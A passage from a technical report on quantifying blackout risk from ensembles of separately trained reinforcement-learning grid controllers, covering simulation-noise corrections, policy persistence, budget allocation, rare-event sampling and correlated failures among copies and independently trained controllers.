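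These five policies are an illustration, not a random sample, so the 84% applies only to them, not to the recipe that produced them. To estimate the recipe's variance from a random sample of equally weighted policies, an analyst should divide the sum of squares by $K - 1$ instead of $K$.

For rare cascades, the policy's share of the variance can be small even when the policy matters a great deal. Suppose one policy in ten cascades on 10% of events and the others never do. The mean is 0.01, the total variance is 0.0099, and the variance across policies, $V$, is 0.0009, or only 9% of the total. Even if we knew the bad policy was in control, the outcome of a single event would be mostly chance. The standard deviation across policies is a better guide to how much the policy matters, since at 0.03 it is three times the mean.

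### Correcting for simulation noise

The analyst has only the estimates $\hat p_i$, and these differ even if the policies are identical. Guo and colleagues ran ten batches of 2,000 simulated cascades, all with the same model of a standard 300-node test grid, and the estimated probability of a large loss varied considerably between batches. If each batch had used a different policy, an analyst could easily have mistaken this noise for a difference between policies.

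Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, give the size of the error. If $S^2$ is the ordinary sample variance of the $\hat p_i$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = V + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X) - V}{N}.$$

The extra term is the chance part of the variance divided by the number of simulations per policy. It does not depend on $K$, so adding policies does not reduce it. In the example with one bad policy in ten, the chance part is 0.009, so with ten simulations per policy the extra term is 0.0009, which doubles the apparent between-policy variance.

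To correct for this, the analyst estimates the noise from the same simulations and subtracts it:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_i (\hat p_i - \hat{\bar p})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{\hat p_i(1 - \hat p_i)}{N-1}.$$

Here $\hat{\bar p}$ is the average of the estimates. The formula is for equally weighted policies with $N$ simulations each, and Goda gives a more general version, due to Sun and colleagues, that allows a different number of simulations for each policy. If the ensemble is a fixed list with unequal weights, the corresponding estimate is

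$$\hat V = \sum_i w_i(\hat p_i - \hat{\bar p})^2 - \sum_i w_i(1 - w_i)\,\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{N-1},$$

where $\hat{\bar p}$ is now the weighted average.

Suppose four equally weighted policies produce 0, 1, 2 and 12 large cascades in 100 simulations each. The sample variance is 0.0031 and the noise term is 0.0003, so $\hat V$ is about 0.0028 and the standard deviation across policies is about 0.05. If the last policy had produced 1 cascade instead of 12, the sample variance would be 0.00007 and the noise term 0.00010, making $\hat V$ negative. The four policies would then differ by no more than chance would explain, and the analyst could report the estimate as zero, since a true variance cannot be negative. This would not prove that the policies are equally safe, because 100 simulations per policy are too few to detect many differences between small probabilities.

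Goda shows that two simulations per policy are enough for an unbiased estimate of $V$. Two independent cascades under the same policy have only the policy in common, so the covariance of their outcomes equals $V$. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is

$$V = \Pr(\text{both cascade}) - \bar p^{\,2}.$$

This design spreads the computing budget across many policies but gives almost no information about any one of them. It can show that some policies must be bad, but not which ones. How to divide the budget between the loops is a separate question.

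These corrections assume that the simulations are independent. Analysts often run every policy through the same list of random faults, so that no policy gets an easier test than another. An unusually severe list then raises all the estimates together, which shifts the mean but adds less to the spread, so the formula subtracts too much. Zhang and Chen found that Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the random inputs evenly over their ranges, also undermines this type of correction unless the number of simulations per policy grows with the total budget.

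### Averages and votes

Combining the policies into one controller and simulating only that would take less computing, but the analyst would be simulating a controller that nobody has installed.

*Bayesian controller fusion* is a method that combines policies on purpose. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, trained an ensemble of $M$ policies in simulation. In each state, policy $m$ gives a normal distribution for the action, with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The method merges these into a single normal distribution with

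$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2) - \mu^2.$$

It then combines the result with the output of a controller that engineers wrote by hand, giving more influence to whichever has the smaller variance. If the hand-written controller proposes $\mu_h$ with variance $\sigma_h^2$, the mean of the final action is

$$\frac{\mu\,\sigma_h^2 + \mu_h\,\sigma^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

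Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. Half the policies steer left, at −1, and half steer right, at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The merged distribution has a mean of 0, which is straight at the obstacle, and a variance of 1.01. If the hand-written controller steers right at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the final mean is 0.73. The hand-written controller mostly determines the result because the policies disagree, which is the purpose of the method.

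On a real robot in a cluttered office, a learned policy on its own failed on both test routes. The hand-written controller completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the fused controller completed them in 135 and 117. A longer paper, *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021), calls the fused controller a compositional policy. A risk estimate should treat it as a policy in its own right. If a vendor installs a fused controller, each member of the analyst's ensemble should be a complete fused controller from a separate run of the whole procedure. If the vendor installs a single learned policy, a simulation of the fused controller could show the robot safely completing a route on which the installed policy would crash.

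Part of the robot's improvement came from the hand-written rule, so that experiment does not isolate the effect of merging policies. Gross and colleagues' experiment with a majority vote among five taxi policies does isolate it. The vote hides the risk of failure on the seven-job task but overstates it on the eight-job task. There, the voting taxi always fails, while a taxi driven by one of the five policies at random fails with probability 0.954, because policy 2 still succeeds 23% of the time. An analyst therefore can't treat the vote as either an optimistic or a pessimistic bound.

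Gross and colleagues also built a "permissive" policy, which may take any action that at least one of the five policies would take in the current state. On the ten-job task, each of the five always fails, but the best sequence of permitted actions always succeeds. A controller that switches between policies from step to step can therefore produce outcomes that none of them would produce alone.

Researchers who predict the motion of robots face a similar choice with ensembles of *dynamics models*, networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. *HopCast* (2025) compared ways to carry such an ensemble through many steps. One method merged the models' predictions into a single normal distribution at every step and drew the next states from it. Its prediction intervals were too wide, and on average its stated uncertainty matched the actual errors less well than that of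 a method that followed separate simulated paths. These ensembles represent uncertainty about the environment rather than the controller, but the mistake is similar because merging discards the link between a model's predictions at one step and at the next.

### Keeping the same policy from one event to the next

Even an analyst who keeps the policies separate has to decide how often to draw a new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) tested this choice with ensembles of five dynamics models, either redrawing the model for each simulated path at every step or keeping the same one for the whole trial. Keeping the same model reflects the fact that the true dynamics do not change over time. It also lets the analyst separate epistemic uncertainty, which is the variance of the models' average predictions, from aleatory uncertainty,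 which is the average variance within each model.

In those experiments, the choice made little difference to the robots' performance. But the robots replanned after every action, which probably corrected many of the errors. A risk estimate has no such correction, and it often covers many events over the life of a controller, so the effect can be much larger.

Take again the ensemble in which one policy in ten cascades on 10% of events and the others never do. Over 100 events, the expected number of cascades is one, however often the simulation draws a new policy. The probabilities are very different:

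| New policy drawn | Expected cascades | At least one cascade | Five or more cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for all 100 events | 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| Every 20 events | 1 | 37% | 4.8% |
| At every event | 1 | 63% | 0.3% |

If the simulation keeps one policy for the whole run, there is a 90% chance of no cascades and a 10% chance of a controller that causes about ten. If it redraws the policy at every event, there is instead a 1% risk of a cascade at each event. Redrawing overstates the chance of at least one cascade by a factor of six and understates the chance of five or more by a factor of almost thirty. The mean number of cascades is the same under both methods, so an analyst who checks only the mean will not notice the error.

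The middle row is right for an operator who replaces the controller with a newly trained one after every 20 events. The simulation should draw a new policy exactly when the real system would get one. The table also assumes that the operator leaves the controller in service after a cascade. An operator who switched it off after the first or second cascade would rarely see five cascades.

The law of total variance shows why persistence matters more as the events add up. If one policy stays in control for $n$ events and chance is independent between events, the number of cascades $Y$ has variance

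$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = n \sum_i w_i\, p_i(1 - p_i) + n^2 V.$$

The chance part of the variance grows in proportion to $n$, and the policy part in proportion to $n^2$. For one event in the example, the chance part is 0.009 and the policy part is 0.0009, so uncertainty about the policy accounts for 9% of the variance. For 100 events, the parts are 0.9 and 9, and that share rises to 91%.

Nuclear analysts follow a similar rule for components that share an unknown failure rate. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells analysts to use the same sampled value for every element of the risk model that shares a parameter. It calls this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. If two identical pumps have an uncertain failure probability $q$, and they fail independently once $q$ is known, the chance that both fail is the average of $q^2$, which exceeds the square of the average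 of $q$ by the variance of $q$. Drawing $q$ independently for each pump would omit that variance, just as independent draws for two events omit $V$. The same reasoning applies when several controllers run copies of one policy.

### What to report

The analyst should report the mean cascade probability, the distribution of $p_i$ across policies, and the probability that $p_i$ exceeds the highest level the operator would tolerate. Seismic hazard analysis provides a precedent for showing the distribution. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee's approach, which keeps aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout a study and shows users the full epistemic uncertainty.

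The simplest way to present the results of an ensemble of 20 policies is to list or plot all 20 estimates, with their weights and the number of simulations behind each. Training more policies makes the estimate of the mean more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between policies, so the spread of the estimates is not an error bar on the mean. A report that gives only "0.01 ± 0.03" doesn't show whether 0.03 is the spread or the error in the mean. When the distribution is skewed, such a range can also include negative probabilities, as this one does.

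The probability of exceeding a tolerable level $t$ is the total weight of the policies above it:

$$\Pr(p_i > t) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[p_i > t].$$

If the taxi operator would tolerate a 10% chance of failure on the seven-job task, the probability that the installed controller exceeds that limit is 0.6, because three of the five policies do. In the example with one bad policy in ten, the mean of 0.01 is well below a tolerable level of 0.05, but the installed controller has a 10% chance of being at twice the tolerable level.

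Simulation noise can distort this figure badly when many policies are near the limit. If every policy had a true cascade probability of 0.04 and the analyst ran 100 simulations of each, about 21% of the policies would appear to exceed 0.05. Policies near the limit need more simulations, because correcting the variance does not show which side of the limit each policy is on.

*Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and Zhou, 2017), which mentions power systems as one application, recommends two other summaries of the bad end of the distribution: a high quantile, such as the value that 95% of the $p_i$ do not exceed, and the average of the $p_i$ beyond a quantile. With few policies, a small change in the chosen level can change the quantile a lot. In the example, the 90% quantile is 0 and the 91% quantile is 0.1. The average over the worst 10% is 0.1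 because it includes the bad policy that the 90% quantile misses.

Some decisions need only the mean:

- **A single event.** An operator who has to decide whether to leave the controller on during tonight's storm needs the probability that this one event cascades, which is $\bar p$.
- **Costs that add up.** If every cascade costs the same and the operator can absorb several, the expected cost over any period is proportional to $\bar p$, even if one policy stays in control throughout.
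- **A limit on the mean.** The NRC designed its numerical guidelines for the frequency of reactor core damage to be compared with mean values. These means have to include the uncertainties in the inputs, and any model uncertainties that the assessment represents explicitly. By that standard, the figure for a grid controller would be the mean over the whole ensemble and not the result for one convenient policy.

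Even when the decision depends only on the mean, the analyst should recalculate $\bar p$ with other plausible weights, because the probabilities given to different models are subjective, as the NRC points out.

An operator needs the distribution if a second cascade would do much more damage than the first, for example because the first used up the reserves. Zhu and colleagues consider extreme cases especially important when a decision is irrevocable. Deploying a controller that the operator cannot easily replace is close to irrevocable.

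Whether more information is worth gathering also depends on the distribution. Suppose the learned controller has a mean cascade probability of 0.01, and the operator could instead use a conventional controller with a known probability of 0.02. On the means alone, the learned controller is better. If a test could reveal whether it is the one bad policy in ten, the operator would keep it when it passed and switch to the conventional controller when it failed. The overall probability would then fall to 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002. If all ten policies had a cascade probability of 0.01, the mean would be the same, but the test would not reduce the risk.

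## How many policies and how many simulations are enough

The size of an ensemble limits what a clean result can rule out. Call a policy dangerous if its conditional cascade probability is above what the operator would tolerate, and let $f$ be the fraction of dangerous policies among those that a recipe produces. The chance that $K$ independent training runs produce no dangerous policy is $(1-f)^K$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $f$ gives a 95% upper bound:

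$$f_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}.$$

| Policies trained, none dangerous | Upper bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

Therefore, even if ten policies are all clean, the training recipe could still go wrong one time in four. With about 20 or more policies, the bound is close to $3/K$, so halving it takes twice as many training runs.

In the earlier example, one policy in ten cascades on 10% of events and the others never do. Ten training runs have a 35% chance of producing no bad policy, in which case the analyst would estimate both the mean and the between-policy variance as zero. A 95% chance of at least one bad policy requires 29 runs, or about 1,530 if bad policies are as rare as the one-in-512 maze agent.

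Estimating $f$, rather than bounding it, requires a prior. If every value of $f$ is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next policy is dangerous after $K$ clean ones is $1/(K+2)$, or about 8% for ten policies. Under that prior, the average value of $f$ is one half, which is probably too pessimistic for a commercial product. But with only ten policies, the answer would depend just as strongly on any other prior.

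Only independent training runs count towards $K$, so ten checkpoints from one run count as one. Each policy must also pass the acceptance test, because the deployed policy passed it. The bound applies only to the analyst's training recipe, so a hundred clean policies trained with the wrong software library provide little evidence about the vendor's controller.

The analyst also has to run enough simulations of each policy to call it clean. The same formula applies, with simulations in place of policies. If none of $N$ simulations of policy $i$ produces a large cascade, the upper bound on $p_i$ is about $3/N$. Ruling out a cascade probability of 0.01 therefore takes about 300 simulations per policy, none of which produces a large cascade.

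### Seed counts for comparing averages

Reinforcement-learning researchers also ask how many seeds are enough, but usually to find out whether one method scores higher than another on average. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the chances of seeing a difference that does not exist and of missing one that does. In its example, as in the HalfCheetah experiment of Henderson and colleagues, two groups of five seeds differed significantly (p = 0.031) although the two algorithms actually performed equally well.

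The standard formula for the number of seeds per method is

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference to detect. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_\alpha + z_\beta$ is 2.8. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied this to language models trained further by reinforcement learning, where $\sigma$ was about 5 percentage points. A five-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain 44, and a two-point gain about 100.

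A rare bad policy barely changes an average, so none of these numbers is a suitable size for a policy ensemble. Suppose one policy in 50 scores 10 points below the rest. The average falls by 0.2 points, and by the formula, detecting that drop would take about 9,800 seeds per method. An analyst who looks at each policy separately needs only 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such policy.

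Researchers who compare averages can also reduce $\sigma$ instead of adding seeds. Verma found that storing a model's weights in 4-bit rather than 16-bit format cut the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. A risk analyst can't do this, because the ensemble is meant to measure the variation between seeds, and switching to a recipe with less variation would produce an ensemble for a different controller.

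### Dividing a budget between training and simulation

Running more simulations of each policy reduces test noise but not the variation between training runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of network to find a red ball in a small grid world, with 30 seeds each, and tested every trained agent several times. Using three rounds of testing instead of one would reduce the number of seeds per network needed to detect a five-point difference in success rate only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from training. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, 76% of the variation was test noise, so three rounds would reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46.

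An analyst can work out the best division for the mean cascade probability. Let $V$ be the between-policy variance and $W = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$ the average variance of one outcome when the policy is known. With $K$ randomly trained, equally weighted policies and $N$ independent simulations of each, the variance of the estimated mean is

$$\frac{V}{K} + \frac{W}{KN}.$$

Increasing $N$ reduces only the second term. If one training run costs $c_T$ and one simulation costs $c_S$, the total budget is $B = K(c_T + N c_S)$. Substituting for $K$ and multiplying the error variance by $B$ gives

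$$\Big(V + \frac{W}{N}\Big)(c_T + N c_S) = V c_T + W c_S + N V c_S + \frac{W c_T}{N}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on $N$. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_T\, W}{c_S\, V}}.$$

The best number of simulations per policy, $N$, does not depend on the budget, so an analyst with a larger budget should train more policies and keep $N$ the same.

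In the example with one bad policy in ten, $W = 0.009$ and $V = 0.0009$. Suppose that training a policy takes ten hours and simulating a cascade takes one second. Then $N^* = \sqrt{36{,}000 \times 10} = 600$, or ten minutes of simulation for every ten hours of training. A budget of 500 processor-hours gives these results:

| Simulations per policy | Policies | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
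| 10 | 49 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.0045 |
| 600 | 49 | 0.0043 |
| 3,600 | 45 | 0.0045 |
| 36,000 | 25 | 0.0060 |
| 1,764,000 | 1 | 0.0300 |

Anything between 100 and 3,600 simulations per policy is nearly as good as the optimum, so a rough guess at $V$ and $W$ is enough. The last row, with its single policy, is the worst choice but can look the most precise. If that policy were the bad one, the analyst would report a cascade probability of 0.1000, ten times the true mean of 0.01, with a standard error of 0.0002.

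Even the best division leaves a standard error of 0.0043, which is 43% of the mean. Halving the error would take 2,000 hours. Unequal weights increase the standard error, because $V/K$ becomes $V\sum_i w_i^2$. With weights that represent a developer keeping the best of five policies, 20 policies give about the same precision as six or seven equally weighted ones.

Reveron-Fonseca's measurements allow the same calculation for a real system. A run of the smaller network took 4.7 minutes, and about 2,200 test episodes took about a minute. For the success rate, the variance between seeds was 0.0032, and the variance of a single episode on a new map was about 0.24. The best number of test episodes per run is therefore about 880, which takes 24 seconds.

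Before the main experiment, the analyst has to estimate $V$ and $W$ from a small pilot. Zhang and Chen found that a pilot using about a tenth of the budget was enough for their problems. A pilot is less reliable when bad policies are rare. In the example, a pilot of ten policies has a 35% chance of missing the bad kind and giving $V = 0$. The formula would then put the whole remaining budget into simulation, which is the worst row of the table. The analyst should therefore set a minimum value for $V$ and use it whenever the pilot estimate is lower.

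### Quantities other than the mean

Simulation noise averages out over the policies when the analyst estimates the mean. It does not average out in the share of policies above a tolerable limit, because noise can push safe policies over the limit however many the analyst trains. It also does not average out in high quantiles, or in the between-policy variance unless the analyst corrects for noise.

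For such quantities the simulation noise causes a bias, which typically shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Random variation in the choice of policies adds a variance proportional to $1/K$. The mean squared error is therefore roughly

$$\frac{a}{N^2} + \frac{b}{K},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the problem. If simulations are the only cost, the best plan increases $K$ as $B^{2/3}$ and $N$ as $B^{1/3}$. Feng and Song trace this rule to work by Lee in 1998. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve*, give it for quantiles and for averages of a function of the conditional mean. Under the rule, eight times the budget pays for four times as many policies and twice as many simulations of each, and halves the typical error. For a plain mean, four times the budget is enough to halve it.

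The rule assumes that a new outer draw costs nothing. That is reasonable when the draw is a few random numbers describing the market or the weather, but not when it is ten hours of training. With training included, $1/K = (c_T + N c_S)/B$, and minimising the error over $N$ gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2aB}{b\,c_S}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The training time no longer appears in the formula for the best number of simulations per policy, so for a given total budget it affects only how many policies the analyst can train. For the uncorrected variance in the example, Zhang and Chen's formula with 1.8 million seconds of computing gives about 370 simulations for each of 4,900 policies. With ten hours of training per policy, the best $N$ is still about 370, but the budget covers only 49 policies.

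The growth rates also change: while training takes up most of the budget, eight times the budget allows almost eight times as many policies, rather than the four times given by the two-thirds rule. In the example, simulation takes as many hours per policy as training only when the budget reaches several hundred million hours, so the rule has no practical use there.

An analyst can avoid the problem for the between-policy variance by subtracting the noise. Feng and Song report a result by Sun and colleagues that it is then best to fix the number of simulations per policy and spend any extra budget on more policies. For the share of policies above a limit, Feng and Song describe a method by Broadie and colleagues that gives each new simulation to the scenario (here, a policy) whose estimate is closest to the limit, relative to its error. If the limit is 0.05, a policy with an estimate of 0.20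 after 100 simulations needs no more, while one with a true probability of 0.04 needs about 1,500 before the gap reaches two standard errors. The analyst can usually run that many, since simulation takes much less computing than training here.

Liu, Ding and colleagues also discuss methods that share information between outer scenarios. If the conditional mean changes smoothly with the scenario, one simulation per scenario can be enough, because simulations of nearby scenarios help estimate each scenario's mean. This could work for an uncertain trip setting, which is a single number. It is much less promising for separately trained networks, which have hundreds of thousands of weights and no obvious measure of distance between them that predicts how similarly they behave in a cascade.

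### Simulating rare cascades

The formulas above give the $N$ needed for an ensemble average, but that $N$ can be very large when cascades are rare. Estimating one policy's cascade probability to within 10% takes about $100/p_i$ plain simulations, or a million if $p_i$ is 0.0001. Guo and colleagues ran 50,000 plain simulations of a 300-node grid and found no cascade in which customers lost more than 1,000 megawatts. They found many with only 2,000 simulations by using *importance sampling*, which makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change.

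In their version, the simulator multiplies every component's outage probability by a factor $\eta$, up to a cap. Each simulated cascade $z$ then gets the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{f(z)}{g(z)},$$

where $f(z)$ is its probability in the original model and $g(z)$ its probability in the modified one. The estimate of $p_i$ is the sum of the weights of the large cascades, divided by $N$. For instance, if a cascade involves four unlikely outages and $\eta$ is 1.5, it occurs about five times as often as it should, so it counts for about a fifth of a cascade.

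A larger $\eta$ finds rarer events but makes the estimates for common ones noisier. With $\eta = 2$, Guo and colleagues found losses above 2,000 megawatts, but their estimates for losses below 600 megawatts were worse than with plain simulation. On a real provincial grid in China, importance sampling reduced the variance of the estimated probability by a factor of 20 for losses above 3,000 megawatts and increased it slightly for losses above 1,000. Some of the events they found had probabilities near $10^{-16}$. Finding such an event shows that the model allows it, but a few weighted samples are weak evidence of how likely it is. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes the *cross-entropy method*, which tunes the modified probabilities over several rounds so that the analyst doesn't have to choose them.

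Importance sampling works with a learned controller as long as the analyst changes only the faults. The policy still picks its actions as usual, so its action probabilities are the same in $f$ and $g$ and cancel. The weighted outcomes are no longer 0 or 1, so the noise correction for the between-policy variance must use their sample variance instead of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. A value of $\eta$ that works well for one policy may work poorly for another, because different policies can fail in different ways.

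*Splitting* keeps the original probabilities and copies the cascades that are getting worse. Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, run the simulation in stages and start each stage from a sample of the cascades that completed the previous one. Suppose a blackout requires a cascade to pass four stages, and a tenth of the cascades that enter each stage pass it. The analyst simulates 1,000 cascades up to the first stage, makes 1,000 copies of the roughly 100 that pass it, and continues in the same way. Multiplying the four fractions gives an estimated blackout probability near 0.0001 from 4,000 partial simulations, while 4,000 ordinary simulations would probably produce no blackout.

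Splitting needs chance events after a simulation is copied, or every copy will end the same way. It would therefore be useless in the simulator of Sami and colleagues, where the starting outages determine the whole cascade once the policy is fixed. A related method, *subset simulation*, can search over the starting conditions instead. In *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2025) used it on a nine-node grid to estimate small probabilities of generators losing stability after a fault, and found it more efficient than plain simulation.

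Another option is to search directly for the outages that start a blackout. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, look for minimal sets of outages, which would not cause a blackout if any one outage were removed, and then estimate how many such sets exist. On a model of the Polish grid, their estimate for pairs of lines converged to 540, which an exhaustive search confirmed. On two test grids, the method was at least a hundred times faster than plain simulation. But it assumes that adding more outages to a dangerous set does not change the size of the blackout. That was nearly true without a learned controller, but with one, an extra outage could make the policy choose a different action. The analyst would have to check the assumption and repeat the search for every policy.

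These methods reduce $W$ but not $V$, so they cannot make up for a small ensemble. Suppose cascade probabilities average 0.0001 and have a standard deviation of 0.0001 across policies, with the same training and simulation costs as before. The best $N$ is about 19,000, or more than five hours of simulation per policy. Cutting $W$ by a factor of 20 at no extra cost per simulation lowers the best $N$ to about 4,200 and reduces the error variance of the mean by 46%. Even a perfect simulation method that took no time would reduce that variance by at most 57%.

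### Reusing simulations

An analyst can also use importance-sampling weights to reuse old simulations after the model changes. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this for changes in line failure probabilities in *Quantifying the Influence of Component Failure Probability on Cascading Blackout Risk*. For example, if the simulator gave a line a 0.2 chance of failing at some stage and new data suggest 0.1, a cascade in which the line failed at that stage gets a weight of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and one in which it survived gets a weight of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The reweighted average is an unbiased estimate for the new model and requires no new simulations. For a policy ensemble, an analyst can therefore update the grid model with little extra computation while each policy stays the same.

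Using one policy's simulations to estimate the cascade probability of another would save much more. If the simulations come from policy $j$ and the analyst wants $p_i$, the faults have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel, which leaves only the actions:

$$w_{ij}(z) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Feng and Song use this method to choose which scenarios to simulate and how to pool the results, and it reduced the simulation effort by orders of magnitude in their two applications. Both applications meet the condition that anything that can happen in one scenario must also be possible in the others, but policies often violate it.

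Suppose policies $i$ and $j$ are deterministic, so each always takes the same action in a given state. After a certain pair of outages, policy $j$ always opens line 12 and policy $i$ always opens line 30. Every simulation under policy $j$ then contains an action that policy $i$ would never take, so every weight is zero. The estimate of $p_i$ is therefore zero, even if policy $i$ causes a cascade every time. Feng and Song use a version that divides by the average weight, which would give zero divided by zero here, so the analyst would notice the problem. More simulations of policy $j$ wouldn't fix either estimate, because the cascades that policy $i$ causes never occur under policy $j$.

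Random policies avoid the zeros, but their weights can vary so much that reuse is pointless. If policy $i$ opens a line with probability 0.9 and policy $j$ with probability 0.1, a cascade with five such decisions can have a weight as high as $9^5$, or 59,049. The mean squared weight is about 35,000, so 100,000 reused simulations are worth roughly three new ones. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, they are worth about 82,000. Reuse therefore works best between policies that act alike, but those policies also add the least new information to the ensemble.

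For deterministic policies, comparing actions directly is more useful than reweighting. While simulating a cascade under policy 1, the analyst can check which action policy 2 would take in each state. If the two policies always agree, policy 2 would produce the same cascade given the same random faults, so the analyst can count the result for both. Otherwise, the analyst restarts the simulation under policy 2 from the first state where they disagree. The two policies' estimates are then correlated, so the noise correction for independent simulations no longer applies.

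This comparison also limits how far apart the two cascade probabilities can be. If $d$ is the probability that the policies disagree at least once during a cascade under policy 1, then

$$|p_1 - p_2| \le d,$$

because their outcomes can differ only after a disagreement. If the two agree throughout 1,000 simulated cascades, the 95% upper bound on $d$ is about 0.003. That is reassuring if the operator would tolerate a cascade probability of 0.05. If the limit is 0.001, policy 1 could meet it while policy 2 exceeds it several times over, and the analyst would need at least several thousand more comparisons to rule that out.

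## Several controllers in one system: copies and separate training runs

An operator could install learned controllers at dozens of substations to control the local breakers. The risk then depends on how the policies at different sites are related. A bad training run affects every site if they all run copies of one trained network, but only one site if each controller comes from its own training run.

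The simulation's outer loop determines whether the controllers are copies or separately trained. If they are copies, the analyst draws one policy per pass and installs it at every site. If they were trained separately, the analyst makes a separate draw for each site. In both cases, the policies stay in place from one event to the next, as a single controller would.

### One draw or several

Suppose ten sites have learned controllers and one training run in ten produces a bad policy. The expected number of bad controllers is one, whether the sites run copies or not. The chance of a blackout depends on how many bad controllers it takes to cause one:

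| Bad controllers needed | Chance with copies | Chance with separate training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10% | 65% |
| 2 or more | 10% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 7% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 0.2% |

Copies are safer than separately trained controllers if a single bad controller can black out the grid, but more dangerous if the grid can tolerate two bad ones. An analyst who draws policies independently for copies, or uses one shared draw for separately trained controllers, can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

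Many systems fall between these two cases. If two vendors each supply copies of their own network, the analyst needs one draw per vendor. If a vendor starts every site from the same network and then continues training on local data, the analyst draws the starting network once and simulates the extra training separately for each site. Controllers trained together in one run form a team. The ensemble should then consist of whole teams, because mixing members of different teams would simulate a combination that was never trained together.

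Separately trained controllers can also share a training recipe that the analyst does not know. In the earlier example, two equally likely recipes produce policies with average cascade probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20. If two controllers come from separate runs of the same recipe and face separate events, the probability that both events cascade is (0.02² + 0.20²)/2, or about 0.020. Drawing the recipe separately for each site would give 0.11², or about 0.012, underestimating the risk, so the analyst should draw the recipe once and then draw a separate policy for each controller.

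### The difficulty of a demand

Even when the training recipe is known, separately trained controllers won't necessarily fail independently, because some emergencies may be hard for nearly every policy. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee published a model of the problem in 1985, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains it in detail.

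In the model, writing a program means drawing one at random from all the programs a team might have written for the task. A trained policy is similarly a draw from the policies a recipe can produce. A *demand* is one occasion on which the program must act, and demands also arrive at random. The *difficulty* of a demand $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on it. For a grid controller, a demand would be an initiating event and all the chance faults that follow, and failure would be a large cascade.

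Draw two programs independently and give both the same demand $x$. Each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the random demand gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. When one program fails, the demand is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

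Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with four possible programs and five possible demands. In the table below, 1 marks a failure, and the last column shows the total probability of the demands on which each program fails.

| Program (probability of being written) | $x_1$ (0.99) | $x_2$ (0.001) | $x_3$ (0.004) | $x_4$ (0.0045) | $x_5$ (0.0005) | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
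| 1 (0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0055 |
| 2 (0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0085 |
| 3 (0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0085 |
| 4 (0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Difficulty $\theta$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

A random program fails on a random demand with probability 0.0058. The probability that two programs both fail depends on what they share:

| | Separate demands | Same demand |
|---|---|---|
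| Separate programs | 0.0000336 | 0.0037 |
| Copies of one program | 0.0000465 | 0.0058 |

Two separate programs given separate demands fail independently, so the probability that both fail is 0.0058². If they are given the same demand, its difficulty affects both, and the probability rises to the average of $\theta^2$, which is 0.0037, or 110 times as high. Two copies of one program given the same demand always fail together, so the second copy adds no protection.

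For copies on separate demands, the analyst averages the square of each program's failure probability:

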